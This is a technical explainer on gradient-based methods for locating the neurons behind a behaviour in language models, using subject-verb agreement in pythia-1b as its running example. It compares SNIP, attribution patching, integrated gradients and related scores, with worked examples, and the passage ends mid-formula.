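# Gradient-based neuron attribution versus single-step gradient pruning for locating behaviour-relevant units in neural networks

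## What does it mean to locate the units behind a behaviour?

A trained neural network turns an input into an output through very many simple numerical parts. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, often start from an observable behaviour, such as a language model putting the right verb after a plural subject, and look for the parts that produce it. They call this step localisation. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, places localisation before any attempt to change a model, so that researchers first find the responsible components and then adjust them.

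Testing the parts of a large network one by one takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually rank them with gradients instead. These methods differ in where and how many times they take the gradient, and both choices affect which parts rank highest.

### Units and the behaviour metric

Most current language models are transformers, which process a sentence as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) passed through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, whose attention heads carry information from one token to another, and a feed-forward (MLP) block, which works on each token separately. The MLP block expands its input into a long list of numbers, applies a non-linear function to them, and projects the result back down to the original size. A neuron is one position in that list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token. *The Emergence and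 Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) closely examines Pythia-1b, a small open model with 16 layers of 8,192 neurons each, or 131,072 in all.

A unit is any part of the network that an experimenter can switch off separately. It is usually a neuron, and sometimes an attention head, a row of weights or a single connection. The choice of unit affects the count. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed about a hundredth as many units when they used the values inside the MLP block as when they used the block's outputs. They also counted the same neuron at two tokens as two units, which multiplies the total by the number of tokens.

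The running example is subject-verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model should continue with "are" rather than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, which a final step converts into a probability. The behaviour metric is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. A positive value means the right form scores higher on average. Pythia-1b averages 3.48 on sentences of this type, which makes the right verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

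The logit difference changes smoothly, so it has a usable gradient, whereas accuracy stays flat until the two verbs swap rank and then jumps. The metric is also deliberately narrow. A neuron that raises the logits of "is" and "are" by the same amount leaves it unchanged, even if that neuron contributes heavily to predicting that a verb comes next.

The gradient of the metric with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes. If raising the activation by 0.01 raises the logit difference by 0.02, the gradient is 2. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes this rate for every neuron in a single backward pass.

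### The search problem

Attach to each of the $n$ units a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1. In place of its ordinary activation $a_i$, the unit now puts out

$$m_i\,a_i + (1-m_i)\,r_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is a reference value that stands in for the unit when it is off. A mask value of 1 leaves the unit intact and 0 switches it off. Write $f(m)$ for the behaviour metric of the network under the whole list of masks $m$. Then $f(1,\dots,1)$ is the score of the intact network and $f(0,\dots,0)$ the score with every unit off. Later layers compute their activations from whatever the earlier layers pass on, so switching off an early neuron can change many others downstream. That is one reason why the effects of separate units need not add up.

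Locating the behaviour now means choosing a set of at most $k$ units that accounts for it, where $k$ is the budget. A direct search would try every set. There are $2^n$ sets of $n$ units, which for the neurons of pythia-1b is a number with more than 39,000 digits. Fixing the size in advance still leaves too many sets to try, since there are about $10^{76}$ ways to pick 18 neurons out of 131,072.

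The obvious fallback is to ablate one unit at a time by switching it off, running the network forward and recording the change in the metric. As Zhang and colleagues note, the computation required grows in proportion to the number of units. For pythia-1b and the 400 sentence pairs that Yao and colleagues used for their search, this would take about 52 million sentence-level runs. It still wouldn't test any combinations of units, of which there are 8.6 billion pairs alone.

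*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) proves that finding the neurons vital to a behaviour is PSPACE-hard in models of biological circuits, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The proof relies on the difficulty of simulating circuits with feedback loops. A single forward pass of a transformer is easy to simulate, so the theorem does not directly apply to transformers.

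"Smallest" also has several meanings, which *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes. A set is locally minimal if dropping any one unit breaks it, subset-minimal if dropping any group of units breaks it, and cardinally minimal if no smaller set works. Suppose one neuron in a set adds 2 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2. Dropping either shifts the metric, but dropping both leaves it unchanged, so a locally minimal set can still contain neurons it doesn't need. Yao and colleagues did find neurons that work against agreement. They greedily pruned 21 candidate neurons to a final set of 18, and they give no guarantee that it is the smallest.

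Gradients avoid much of this computation, but they give only an approximation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a sentence much like the running example, "The keys on the table". Many neurons respond differently to "keys" and "key" without affecting the verb. A neuron scores highly only if its activation changes with whether the subject is singular or plural, and that change shifts the logit difference. The gradient measures the second condition. But a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and switching a neuron off is often a large one. Yao and colleagues therefore treat their gradient scores as a source of hypotheses, then test the chosen neurons by ablation.

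### What a unit puts out when it is off

A neuron has no natural "off" value, so the experimenter must choose a reference value. Common choices are zero, the neuron's average over a dataset, its value on an unrelated input (resampling), and its value on a contrasting input that differs only in the relevant respect, here "The key to the cabinet".

Suppose two hypothetical neurons, P and Q, each add their activation directly to the logit difference on a plural sentence. P has activation 3 after plural subjects and 1 after singular ones. Q has activation 5 after both.

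| Reference value | Drop from switching off P | Drop from switching off Q |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 1 | 0 |
| Contrasting input | 2 | 0 |

Q is the more important neuron when the reference is zero, but it has no importance with either of the other references. Both results are valid. Q gives "are" a constant advantage whatever the subject is, and whether that counts as part of "agreement" depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

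Whether zero is a good stand-in for "no information" depends on the neuron. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, describe a neuron in a Gemma model that promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. For this neuron, zero is roughly neutral, whereas the activation from a contrasting sentence pushes the model towards the wrong verb.

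The choice of replacement value changes the results considerably. Han and colleagues used gradient scores to pick out neurons for one language task in Qwen2.5-32B, then switched them off during other language tasks. Accuracy fell by 19.6 percentage points when the replacement values came from contrasting inputs, 8.5 with zeros and 6.2 with averages. On formal reasoning tasks, averages lowered accuracy more than zeros did (8.0 points against 6.2). In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) removed the influence of the selection method by choosing coordinates inside the attention heads at random. With half of them off, Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 50% with averages and 48% with zeros, but to between 18% and 27% with values resampled from random or generated text.

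Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give the most useful account of why this happens. Replacing a unit's value can do harm through deletion, because the network loses the information the unit carried, and through what they call spoofing, because the new value carries misleading information. Only the harm from deletion measures the unit's importance. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the right name, this constant caused, for the median component, 11% of the damage that zeros caused and 33% of the damage that averages caused. By their account, most of the damage measured by the usual ablations therefore comes from spoofing.

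The ranking of the components also changes. The ranking by zeros had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking by contrasting inputs, compared with 0.83 for the ranking by averages and 0.91 for the ranking by the optimal constant.

Many researchers prefer contrasting inputs. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite the argument that zeros and averages both push a network too far from any state it could reach. Li and Janson object that someone has to construct a suitable partner for every sentence, which is easy for agreement and may be impossible for broader behaviours. Using a partner sentence also leaves in place everything the two sentences share. Every choice of reference has such problems, and a comparison between two selection methods means little unless both use the same one.

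### Necessary units and sufficient units

When units back each other up or depend on each other, asking which units the network can lose without harm to the behaviour is different from asking which units are enough to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this with logic gates in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose the behaviour is either present (1) or absent (0) and depends on two units, A and B.

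| | Both on | Only A on | Only B on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour needs A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour needs A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Switching off one unit at a time in the intact network tests whether each unit is necessary for the behaviour. In the "and" case, where the behaviour needs both units, removing either one destroys it, so the test finds both. In the "or" case, where either unit is enough, removing one has no effect, so the test finds neither. Starting with both units off and switching on one at a time tests whether each unit is sufficient. This test finds both units in the "or" case and neither in the "and" case.

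In the "or" case, removing either A or B alone preserves the behaviour, but removing both destroys it. Units that are individually safe to remove may therefore not be safe to remove together. Either A or B alone is also a smallest sufficient set, so two methods could return sets with no unit in common and both be right.

Researchers express the necessity and sufficiency of whole sets of units as percentages, though they don't always calculate them the same way. Yao and colleagues measure necessity by how far the logit difference falls towards zero when they replace the set's activations with their averages. They measure sufficiency by how far the model's answer shifts towards the answer for the contrasting sentence when they give the set its activations from that sentence. Their set of 18 neurons and one attention head in pythia-1b scores 78% for necessity, since the logit difference falls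 from 3.48 to 0.76. It scores 83% for sufficiency, since the difference falls to −2.29 and a complete reversal would reach −3.48.

Arora and colleagues measure sufficiency by a different route. They set everything outside the chosen set to its average and ask how much of the behaviour survives. With $S$ for the mask that keeps only the chosen units and $\bar S$ for the mask that keeps only the others, their two measures are

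$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{f(S)-f(0)}{f(1)-f(0)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{f(\bar S)-f(0)}{f(1)-f(0)} .$$

An ideal set has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour should remain once the set is removed. In the swap test of Yao and colleagues, the rest of the network keeps running normally, so a high score shows that the set can steer the verb but does not by itself show that the set could produce agreement with every other neuron switched off. The figures of 18 neurons for pythia-1b and roughly 200 for Llama 3.1 8B, the latter reported by Arora and colleagues, therefore measure different things, even apart from the difference between the models.

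### Four ways to choose

The usual names for the methods obscure how they are related. "Gradient-based attribution" and "pruning" suggest two different kinds of tool, one for explaining networks and one for shrinking them. But SNIP, the pruning method from which the cheapest score comes, is itself gradient-based: it asks how the loss responds to each mask value while all the masks stand at 1. What really separates the methods is the state of the network at which they take the gradient, and whether they take it again after some units have gone. Four procedures cover the field:

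- A one-shot score ranks every unit from a single gradient at the intact network and keeps the top of the list.
- A path average, whose best-known form is integrated gradients, takes the gradient at several points between the reference state and the intact state and ranks units by the mean.
- Iterative re-scoring removes a few low-ranked units, computes new gradients on the reduced network, and repeats until the set fits the budget.
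- Mask optimisation trains the mask values themselves by many steps of gradient descent, with a penalty or a budget that keeps few units on.

A single-gradient score needs by far the least computation, since it takes one backward pass. The path average that Arora and colleagues ran took ten, and mask optimisation needs at least one for every training step.

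## How does a single gradient rank the units?

The ranking that needs the least compute comes from single-shot network pruning (SNIP), which Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) designed to prune networks before training. The same calculation can rank neurons for a behaviour if it is applied to a trained network, with a behaviour metric in place of the training loss. But SNIP scores individual weights and ignores whether an effect is helpful or harmful, and both choices can change which neurons rank highest.

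### From a mask to a score

A weight is the strength of one connection between two neurons. Lee and colleagues multiply each weight $w_j$ by a mask value $c_j$. They define the weight's importance as the change in the loss $L$, the error that training is meant to reduce, when $c_j$ goes from 1 to 0 and every other mask value stays at 1. Measuring this directly takes one forward pass per weight, which usually means millions of passes.

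SNIP replaces the full switch-off with a very small one. Lower $c_j$ slightly below 1 and look at the rate at which the loss responds. Since the network only ever uses the product $c_j w_j$, the chain rule gives

$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_j}\right|_{c=1} = w_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}.$$

One forward and one backward pass produce all the scores. Each score multiplies the gradient by $w_j$ because removing a large weight is a bigger change than removing a small one. A weight of 0.001 with a gradient of 10 scores 0.01, while a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 1. If the loss changed linearly as $c_j$ fell to 0, the size of the score would equal the size of the effect of removing the weight.

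Lee and colleagues then take the absolute value, divide by the sum of the absolute values over all weights, and keep the top $\kappa$ weights, where $\kappa$ is the budget. The division doesn't affect the ranking. In their image experiments, they computed the scores from a single batch of 100 or 128 examples.

Single-step gradient pruning takes the absolute value because the network will be trained afterwards. A weight that currently raises the loss still has a strong influence, and training can use that influence. This reasoning does not apply to a finished network, where a neuron that pushes towards the wrong verb has the opposite effect from one that pushes towards the right verb.

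SNIP's success at pruning untrained networks is also weak evidence that it finds the units behind a behaviour. In *Pruning at Initialization*, Bar and Giryes (2023) computed the scores of SNIP and similar methods on random inputs instead of real images, and the networks' accuracy after training fell only mildly. The scores of an untrained network therefore seem to depend little on the task, although Lee and colleagues argue that the connections they keep are relevant to it. Trained networks are a different case because their weights hold what they have learned. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) used SNIP scores to mark safety-relevant weights in trained language models.

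### Earlier scores for whole neurons

The same derivative appeared in 1989, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, put a mask on each neuron rather than each weight. Understanding the network was one of their stated aims, alongside making it learn better. They define a neuron's relevance as the network's error without the neuron minus its error with it, and estimate this as

$$-\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha=1},$$

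where $E$ is the error and $\alpha_i$ is the mask. They keep the sign, remove the neuron with the smallest relevance, retrain and repeat. A neuron that makes the error worse has negative relevance and goes first. SNIP would keep a unit like that if its effect were large.

In one example, a small network had four inputs, the first of which was enough to give the right answer every time. Removing that input raised the error by 5.36, while removing any of the others made almost no difference. The gradient estimates of these effects were 0.46 for the first input and between −0.03 and 0.01 for the rest. The estimates were good enough to rank the first input highest, but not to measure its effect, which they understated more than tenfold.

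Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, arrived at a similar score for trained image networks. Their unit is the feature map, the grid of activations that one filter produces across an image. Write $h$ for an activation and $C$ for the loss. The first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the slope at one point as a straight line, estimates the loss with $h$ set to zero:

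$$C(h=0) \approx C(h) - h\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial h}.$$

The estimated change is therefore the activation times the gradient, and Molchanov and colleagues rank feature maps by its absolute value.

### From weights to neurons

SNIP multiplies weights by gradients, and Molchanov and colleagues multiply activations by gradients, but the products are closely related. Consider one neuron $i$ with activation $a_i$, on one input and at one token position. Its outgoing weights $w_{1i}, w_{2i}, \dots$ carry its activation to the next layer, where each receiving sum is $z_j = w_{ji}a_i$ plus contributions from other neurons. A small increase in $w_{ji}$ raises $z_j$ by $a_i$ times as much, so for a behaviour metric $f$ the gradient is $\partial f/\partial w_{ji} = a_i\,\partial f/\partial z_j$. Multiplying by the weight and adding up over all outgoing weights gives

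$$\sum_j w_{ji}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{ji}} = a_i\sum_j w_{ji}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = a_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}.$$

The last step holds because the neuron can affect the output only through its outgoing weights. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) prove this as part of a more general result in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*. The right-hand side is the neuron's input-times-gradient score, which multiplies its change from a reference value of zero by the gradient. The signed SNIP terms of a neuron's outgoing weights therefore add up to this score. In a transformer, the outgoing weights of an MLP neuron are in the block's final projection, so the identity applies to the neurons of pythia-1b.

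The number of tokens in a sentence matters little, because every token passes through the same weights. The gradient of a weight therefore already adds up the effects at all positions, and the signed sum becomes the total of activation times gradient over the sentence. Whether the sum uses outgoing or incoming weights matters more. Tanaka and colleagues show that the two sums agree for activation functions such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The sums generally differ for GELU, the smoother function used in the Pythia models.

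Tanaka and colleagues also show that ranking all weights together tends to remove more weights from larger layers. In a simple layered network, the signed scores in each layer add up to the same total, so a layer with more weights has a lower average score. SNIP's absolute scores follow nearly the same pattern, and at high compression SNIP can remove the largest layer entirely, so no signal can pass through the network. This matters less for MLP neurons in a transformer, because the layers usually have equal width and information can also travel around each MLP block.

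### Where the absolute value goes

The identity holds only while the terms keep their signs. Suppose the metric is the sum of two quantities in the next layer, and neurons U and V both have an activation of 1. U's outgoing weights are 5 and −4, and V's are 2 and 1.

| | SNIP terms | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Drop in metric when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 5, −4 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
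| V | 2, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Input-times-gradient ranks V above U, which matches the effect of removing each neuron. Adding up absolute SNIP scores ranks U far above V. Cutting one of U's weights alone would shift the metric by 5, and cutting the other alone would shift it by 4, so U's total is 9. That total doesn't measure the effect of switching off the whole neuron, which cuts both weights at once.

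A similar reversal can happen when averaging over data. Take neurons P and Q again, which push towards "are" by the amount of their activation: 3 after plural subjects and 1 after singular ones for P, and 5 after both for Q. On a singular sentence the right verb is "is", so the same push counts against the metric. With a reference of zero and equal numbers of singular and plural sentences, the scores are:

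| | Plural sentences | Singular sentences | Average first, then absolute value | Absolute value first, then average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 5 | −5 | 0 | 5 |

Q has a large effect on every sentence, but it helps on half of them and does equal harm on the other half, so its effects cancel in the average. P therefore ranks first if the average comes before the absolute value, as in the original SNIP, which uses the gradient of the average loss. Q ranks first if the order is reversed.

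Molchanov and colleagues average the product over the positions in a feature map, take the absolute value for each example, and only then average over examples, because the signed average tends to zero once training has finished. Training ends near a point where the average gradient of the loss is zero for every weight, so the identity's sum over any neuron's outgoing weights is also near zero, no matter how important the neuron is. The older pruning method Optimal Brain Damage drops the first-order term for this reason and relies on the second derivative. However, training does not push the gradient of a logit difference to zero, so the signed average can still be informative for agreement.

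It is unclear how often the choice between weights and activations changes the outcome in practice. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, tried to strip trained image networks down to the connections that compute a single internal feature. For 60 randomly chosen features in each network, they ranked small blocks of weights either by SNIP or by activation times gradient, then checked over 2,000 images how closely the stripped network reproduced the feature. The two scores did about equally well, with activation times gradient slightly ahead at some sizes of the stripped network, and both beat ranking by weight magnitude. But they took absolute values before any averaging in both scores, so the comparison can't show what keeping the signs would have changed.

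### Attribution patching

So far the reference value has been zero. With a general reference $r_i$, the derivative of the metric with respect to a neuron's mask, while all masks stand at 1, is

$$\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial m_i}\right|_{m=1} = (a_i - r_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}.$$

Setting $r_i$ to zero recovers the earlier score, while setting it to the neuron's activation on a contrasting input gives attribution patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe attribution patching in *AtP* as a first-order estimate of activation patching, which replaces the activation and reruns the rest of the network. They credit the approximation to Molchanov and colleagues, among others.

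Attribution patching scores every unit on a sentence pair using two forward passes, one for each sentence, and one backward pass. On a 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B, activation patching would need 2.7 billion forward passes for the neurons alone, counting each neuron separately at each token. Kramár and colleagues therefore rank the units by their attribution patching estimates and apply activation patching only to the highest-ranked ones. This removes false positives, but it misses important neurons whose estimates are wrongly close to zero.

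With the contrasting reference, P now ranks first whether or not we take the absolute value before averaging. On a plural sentence, P scores 2 and Q scores 0, as before. A singular sentence gives the same scores, since P's change in activation and its gradient both switch sign, so P's score is still $(1-3)\times(-1) = 2$.

Other neurons can still have positive scores on some sentences and negative scores on others, and researchers handle this in different ways. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value for each pair so that opposite effects do not cancel. Han and colleagues add signed scores across all examples of a task, measured at the last token before the answer, and select only from neurons with positive totals. That rule would leave out neurons that work against agreement, such as those Yao and colleagues found. A ranking by absolute value would include them without separating them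 from neurons that promote agreement. The simplest remedy is to rank by the size of the average signed score and report the sign next to it.

The estimates can be quite inaccurate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and measured patching effects for the connections of a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were on average about twice as large.

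A Taylor expansion also shows where the error comes from. Write $\delta = r_i - a_i$ for the change in activation. The estimate keeps the term proportional to $\delta$, and the largest part it leaves out is usually

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^2\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial a_i^2},$$

which measures how much the slope itself changes along the way. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, divide the size of this term by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. A value near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. One might expect to predict the error from the curve of the neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it, and that correcting for the local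 curvature alone made the estimates worse. The error depends mostly on what later layers do with the change, including how they combine it with the outputs of other units.

### Metrics with no gradient to follow

To preserve a model's whole output rather than one choice between two verbs, a researcher might use the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the masked network's output from the intact network's. This measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its minimum is zero, reached when the two are identical. The outputs are identical when all the masks are 1, so the gradient there is zero. Every unit therefore gets a score of zero, including units whose removal would ruin the output, and any ranking that appears in practice comes from rounding errors.

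Syed and colleagues point out this failure and instead use task-specific metrics, such as the logit difference. Conmy and colleagues had recommended the divergence for a method that measures the effects of actual replacements. These replacements are large changes, so the flat slope at the starting point does not cause a problem for that method.

Mozer and Smolensky had run into a milder version of the problem. They trained a network to switch its output on when its first two inputs were both on or, as an exception, when all four were off. One hidden neuron handled the rule, which by their count accounts for 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and another handled the exception. When they measured error by the absolute distance from the target, the rule neuron had a relevance of 1.49 and the exception neuron 0.17. With squared error the values were 0.029 and 0.033, which ranks the neurons in the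 wrong order. The slope of a squared error shrinks as the output approaches the target, so the inputs the network handled best contributed least to the relevance scores. The network learned the exception last, so the exception dominated the scores.

The usual loss for language models has the same tendency. It is minus the logarithm of the probability $p$ of the right token, and its gradient with respect to that token's logit is $p-1$. This gradient is −0.5 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, but only −0.01 when the probability is 0.99, so the backward pass starts with a signal 50 times as strong in the first case. A SNIP score based on the loss therefore depends most on the sentences that the model predicts poorly, which is a drawback when the aim is to explain what the model does well. The logit difference avoids this because its gradient is always 1 for the right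 verb's logit and −1 for the wrong verb's.

### Making a score specific to one behaviour

A neuron can score highly on agreement sentences simply because the model needs it for all text. One solution is to compare its importance for the behaviour with its importance in general. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, do this with a ratio:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{I_{\text{behaviour}}(i)}{I_{\text{general}}(i)+\varepsilon},$$

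where each $I$ is the neuron's importance on one dataset and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Their measure of importance is the average size of the neuron's activation, which requires no gradient. They reason that most neurons are close to zero on most inputs, so a large activation is a sign that the neuron is conveying something. It need not be a sign that the rest of the network makes any use of it. Input-times-gradient can take the place of activation size in both halves of the ratio and would cover that condition as well.

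Pochinkov and Schoots tested the ratio by trying to remove the ability to predict computer code while preserving performance on other text. They switched off 2% of the MLP neurons at a time and recomputed the scores after each step, which worked slightly better than removing them all at once. In the OPT model with 6.7 billion parameters, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% when general accuracy had fallen by 20%. Separating Python from other programming languages worked less well, as expected for abilities that have more in common.

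A ratio can also give a high rank to neurons that barely matter. A neuron with an importance of 0.02 for the behaviour and 0.001 in general has a ratio of 20, while one with 4 and 1 has a ratio of only 4. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 changes the ratios to about 0.2 and 3.6, which reverses the order, so $\varepsilon$ needs to be large enough to suppress ratios between tiny values.

Subject-verb agreement poses a further difficulty because it can't be filtered out of English prose the way Pochinkov and Schoots could filter most of the code out of their general text. Even a neuron that does nothing except agreement would have some importance on the general text, which would lower its ratio. A contrasting input instead makes the score specific by cancelling whatever the two sentences share. It keeps any neuron that passes the subject's number to the verb, even if the model also uses that neuron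 to choose between "it" and "they". The ratio would rank such a neuron lower, so the better choice depends on whether the aim is to find every neuron that contributes to agreement or only those that do little else.

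## What does averaging gradients along a path add?

A one-shot score uses the gradient at the intact network, so it misses a unit whose effect has levelled off there. Averaging the gradient along the path from "off" to "on" recovers that effect but requires extra backward passes. The researcher must also choose whether to move one unit along the path or all of them together, and the two give different scores.

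### Saturation

Take a single unit with mask $m$ and a behaviour metric of $f(m) = 1-(1-m)^2$. Removing the unit lowers the metric from 1 to 0. However, the gradient $f'(m) = 2(1-m)$ is 0 at $m=1$, so a one-shot score puts the unit at the bottom of the list, although the whole behaviour depends on it. This happens because the metric is saturated at $m=1$. Turning the unit down to 0.9 lowers the metric by only 0.01, and most of the drop occurs at smaller values of $m$.

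The gradient is 2 when the unit is off, 1 at the halfway point and 0 when it is fully on. Its average is

$$\int_0^1 2(1-m)\,dm = 1,$$

which is exactly the cost of removal. The match is no coincidence, since adding up a slope along an interval always gives the change between its two ends.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the example function $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, but the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5. Multiplying that average by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives 1, the function's total change.

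The gradient at the intact network can also be too large. Suppose a unit has an effect only above a threshold, as in $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$, and its activation is 1.1. The output is 0.1, but activation times gradient is 1.1, which overstates the effect elevenfold. The average gradient along the path is 0.1/1.1, and multiplying it by the activation gives the correct score of 0.1.

### Integrated gradients and completeness

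Sundararajan and colleagues devised integrated gradients to explain a prediction by its inputs, such as the pixels of an image. They draw a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and define the score of input $i$ as

$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $F$ is the network's output and $\alpha$ is the position along the line. The same definition works for masks. Each mask runs from 0 to 1, so the factor in front is 1, and the score of unit $i$ is the average of $\partial f/\partial m_i$ as all the masks rise together.

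In practice, a computer averages the gradient at $T$ evenly spaced points. For the saturated unit, with points at $1/T, 2/T, \dots, 1$, the result is $1-1/T$. One step gives 0, because the only point is the intact network and the method reduces to the one-shot score. Five steps give 0.8 and twenty give 0.95. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a strongly non-linear translation network.

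They also prove that the scores add up to the total change in the output, a property called completeness. For masks,

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(1,\dots,1)-f(0,\dots,0).$$

When all the masks rise by a tiny amount, the metric changes by that amount times the sum of the gradients, and integrating both sides gives the equation. If the scores add up to 2.8 but the logit difference changed by 3.5, completeness fails and the path needs more steps.

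However, completeness fixes only the total, not how it is divided among the units. Suppose the function is $\min(x_1,x_2)$, and the inputs have reference values of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line from the reference to the actual input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which changes the inputs from reference to actual value one at a time and averages over every order, assigns 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

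They nevertheless argued that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs alike, and that path methods are the only methods that satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and they restore uniqueness by adding stronger conditions. Completeness still holds, but the counterexamples weaken the case for integrated gradients as the one natural choice.

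### Moving one unit or moving all of them

The "and" and "or" behaviours from the first section show how the two kinds of path differ. In terms of the masks, the "and" behaviour, which needs both units, is $m_A m_B$, and the "or" behaviour, which needs either one, is $m_A+m_B-m_Am_B$.

| | Cost of removing A alone | A's score when only A moves | A's score when A and B move together |
|---|---|---|---|
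| Behaviour needs A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Behaviour needs A or B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If only A changes along the path, B stays on throughout, and the integral equals the effect of ablating A in the intact network. Sundararajan and colleagues note that this follows from completeness when a single variable changes. A one-unit path therefore takes more computation than ordinary ablation and adds no information, since one forward pass with the unit off gives the same number without approximation.

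If both units move together, each scores 0.5 whether they are backups or partners. The joint path therefore finds backup units that single ablations miss, but its scores don't distinguish a pair of backups from a pair of partners. It also takes much less computation, because each backward pass along the path gives gradients for every unit.

### Versions for internal units

Researchers have adapted integrated gradients to internal units in several ways:

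| Method | What moves along the path | What stays fixed | Do the scores add up to the total change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | One neuron's activation, from zero | The input and all other neurons that don't depend on this one | Not in general |
| Conductance | The whole input, from a reference input | The weights | Yes, within a layer that carries the whole signal |
| EAP-IG | The whole input, from a contrasting input | The weights, and the activation difference that multiplies the gradients | Approximately |
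| Expected gradients | As in EAP-IG, but at one random point per example | As in EAP-IG | Approximately, on average |
| SInGE | One neuron's weights, towards zero | The input and all other weights | No |

Conductance follows most directly from the original definition. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, move the input along a straight line and count only the part of the effect that passes through the neuron. With $y$ for the neuron's activation, the score is

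$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

Each gradient is weighted by how much the neuron's activation is changing at that point on the path. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that the sum of these weighted gradients equals a path integral over the hidden layer, which standard software can compute far more easily than the original formula.

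In a simple layered network, the conductances in any one layer add up to the whole change in the output. This doesn't generally hold for the MLP neurons in one block of a transformer, because information also travels around the block and the neurons account only for what passes through them. Adding up several blocks doesn't give the whole change either, because an effect that passes through two neurons in succession is counted twice.

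Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with ablation in an image classifier. For each of 100 images, they switched off the ten highest-ranked filters one at a time and measured the drop in the predicted label's score. The correlation with these drops was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for activation times gradient at the intact network. They attributed this to the test, since removing one filter while the rest stay on resembles taking a gradient at the intact network. That explanation is plausible, but the result also means that saturation did little harm to activation times gradient on this task.

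Conductance did better when filters were chosen as a group. Filters were selected by their average importance for a set of five image labels, and a new classifier was trained on those filters alone. Over four such sets, five filters chosen by conductance gave an accuracy of 69%, against 57% for activation times gradient. With twenty filters, the accuracies were closer, at 88% and 84%.

EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, is the version closest to the attribution patching of the previous section. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use it to score the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. They blend the numerical representations of the words in "The keys on the cabinet" with those of "The key on the cabinet", run the network on each blend, and average the gradients. Applied to a neuron, the score is

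$$(a_i-r_i)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}\right|_{\text{blend } t/T},$$

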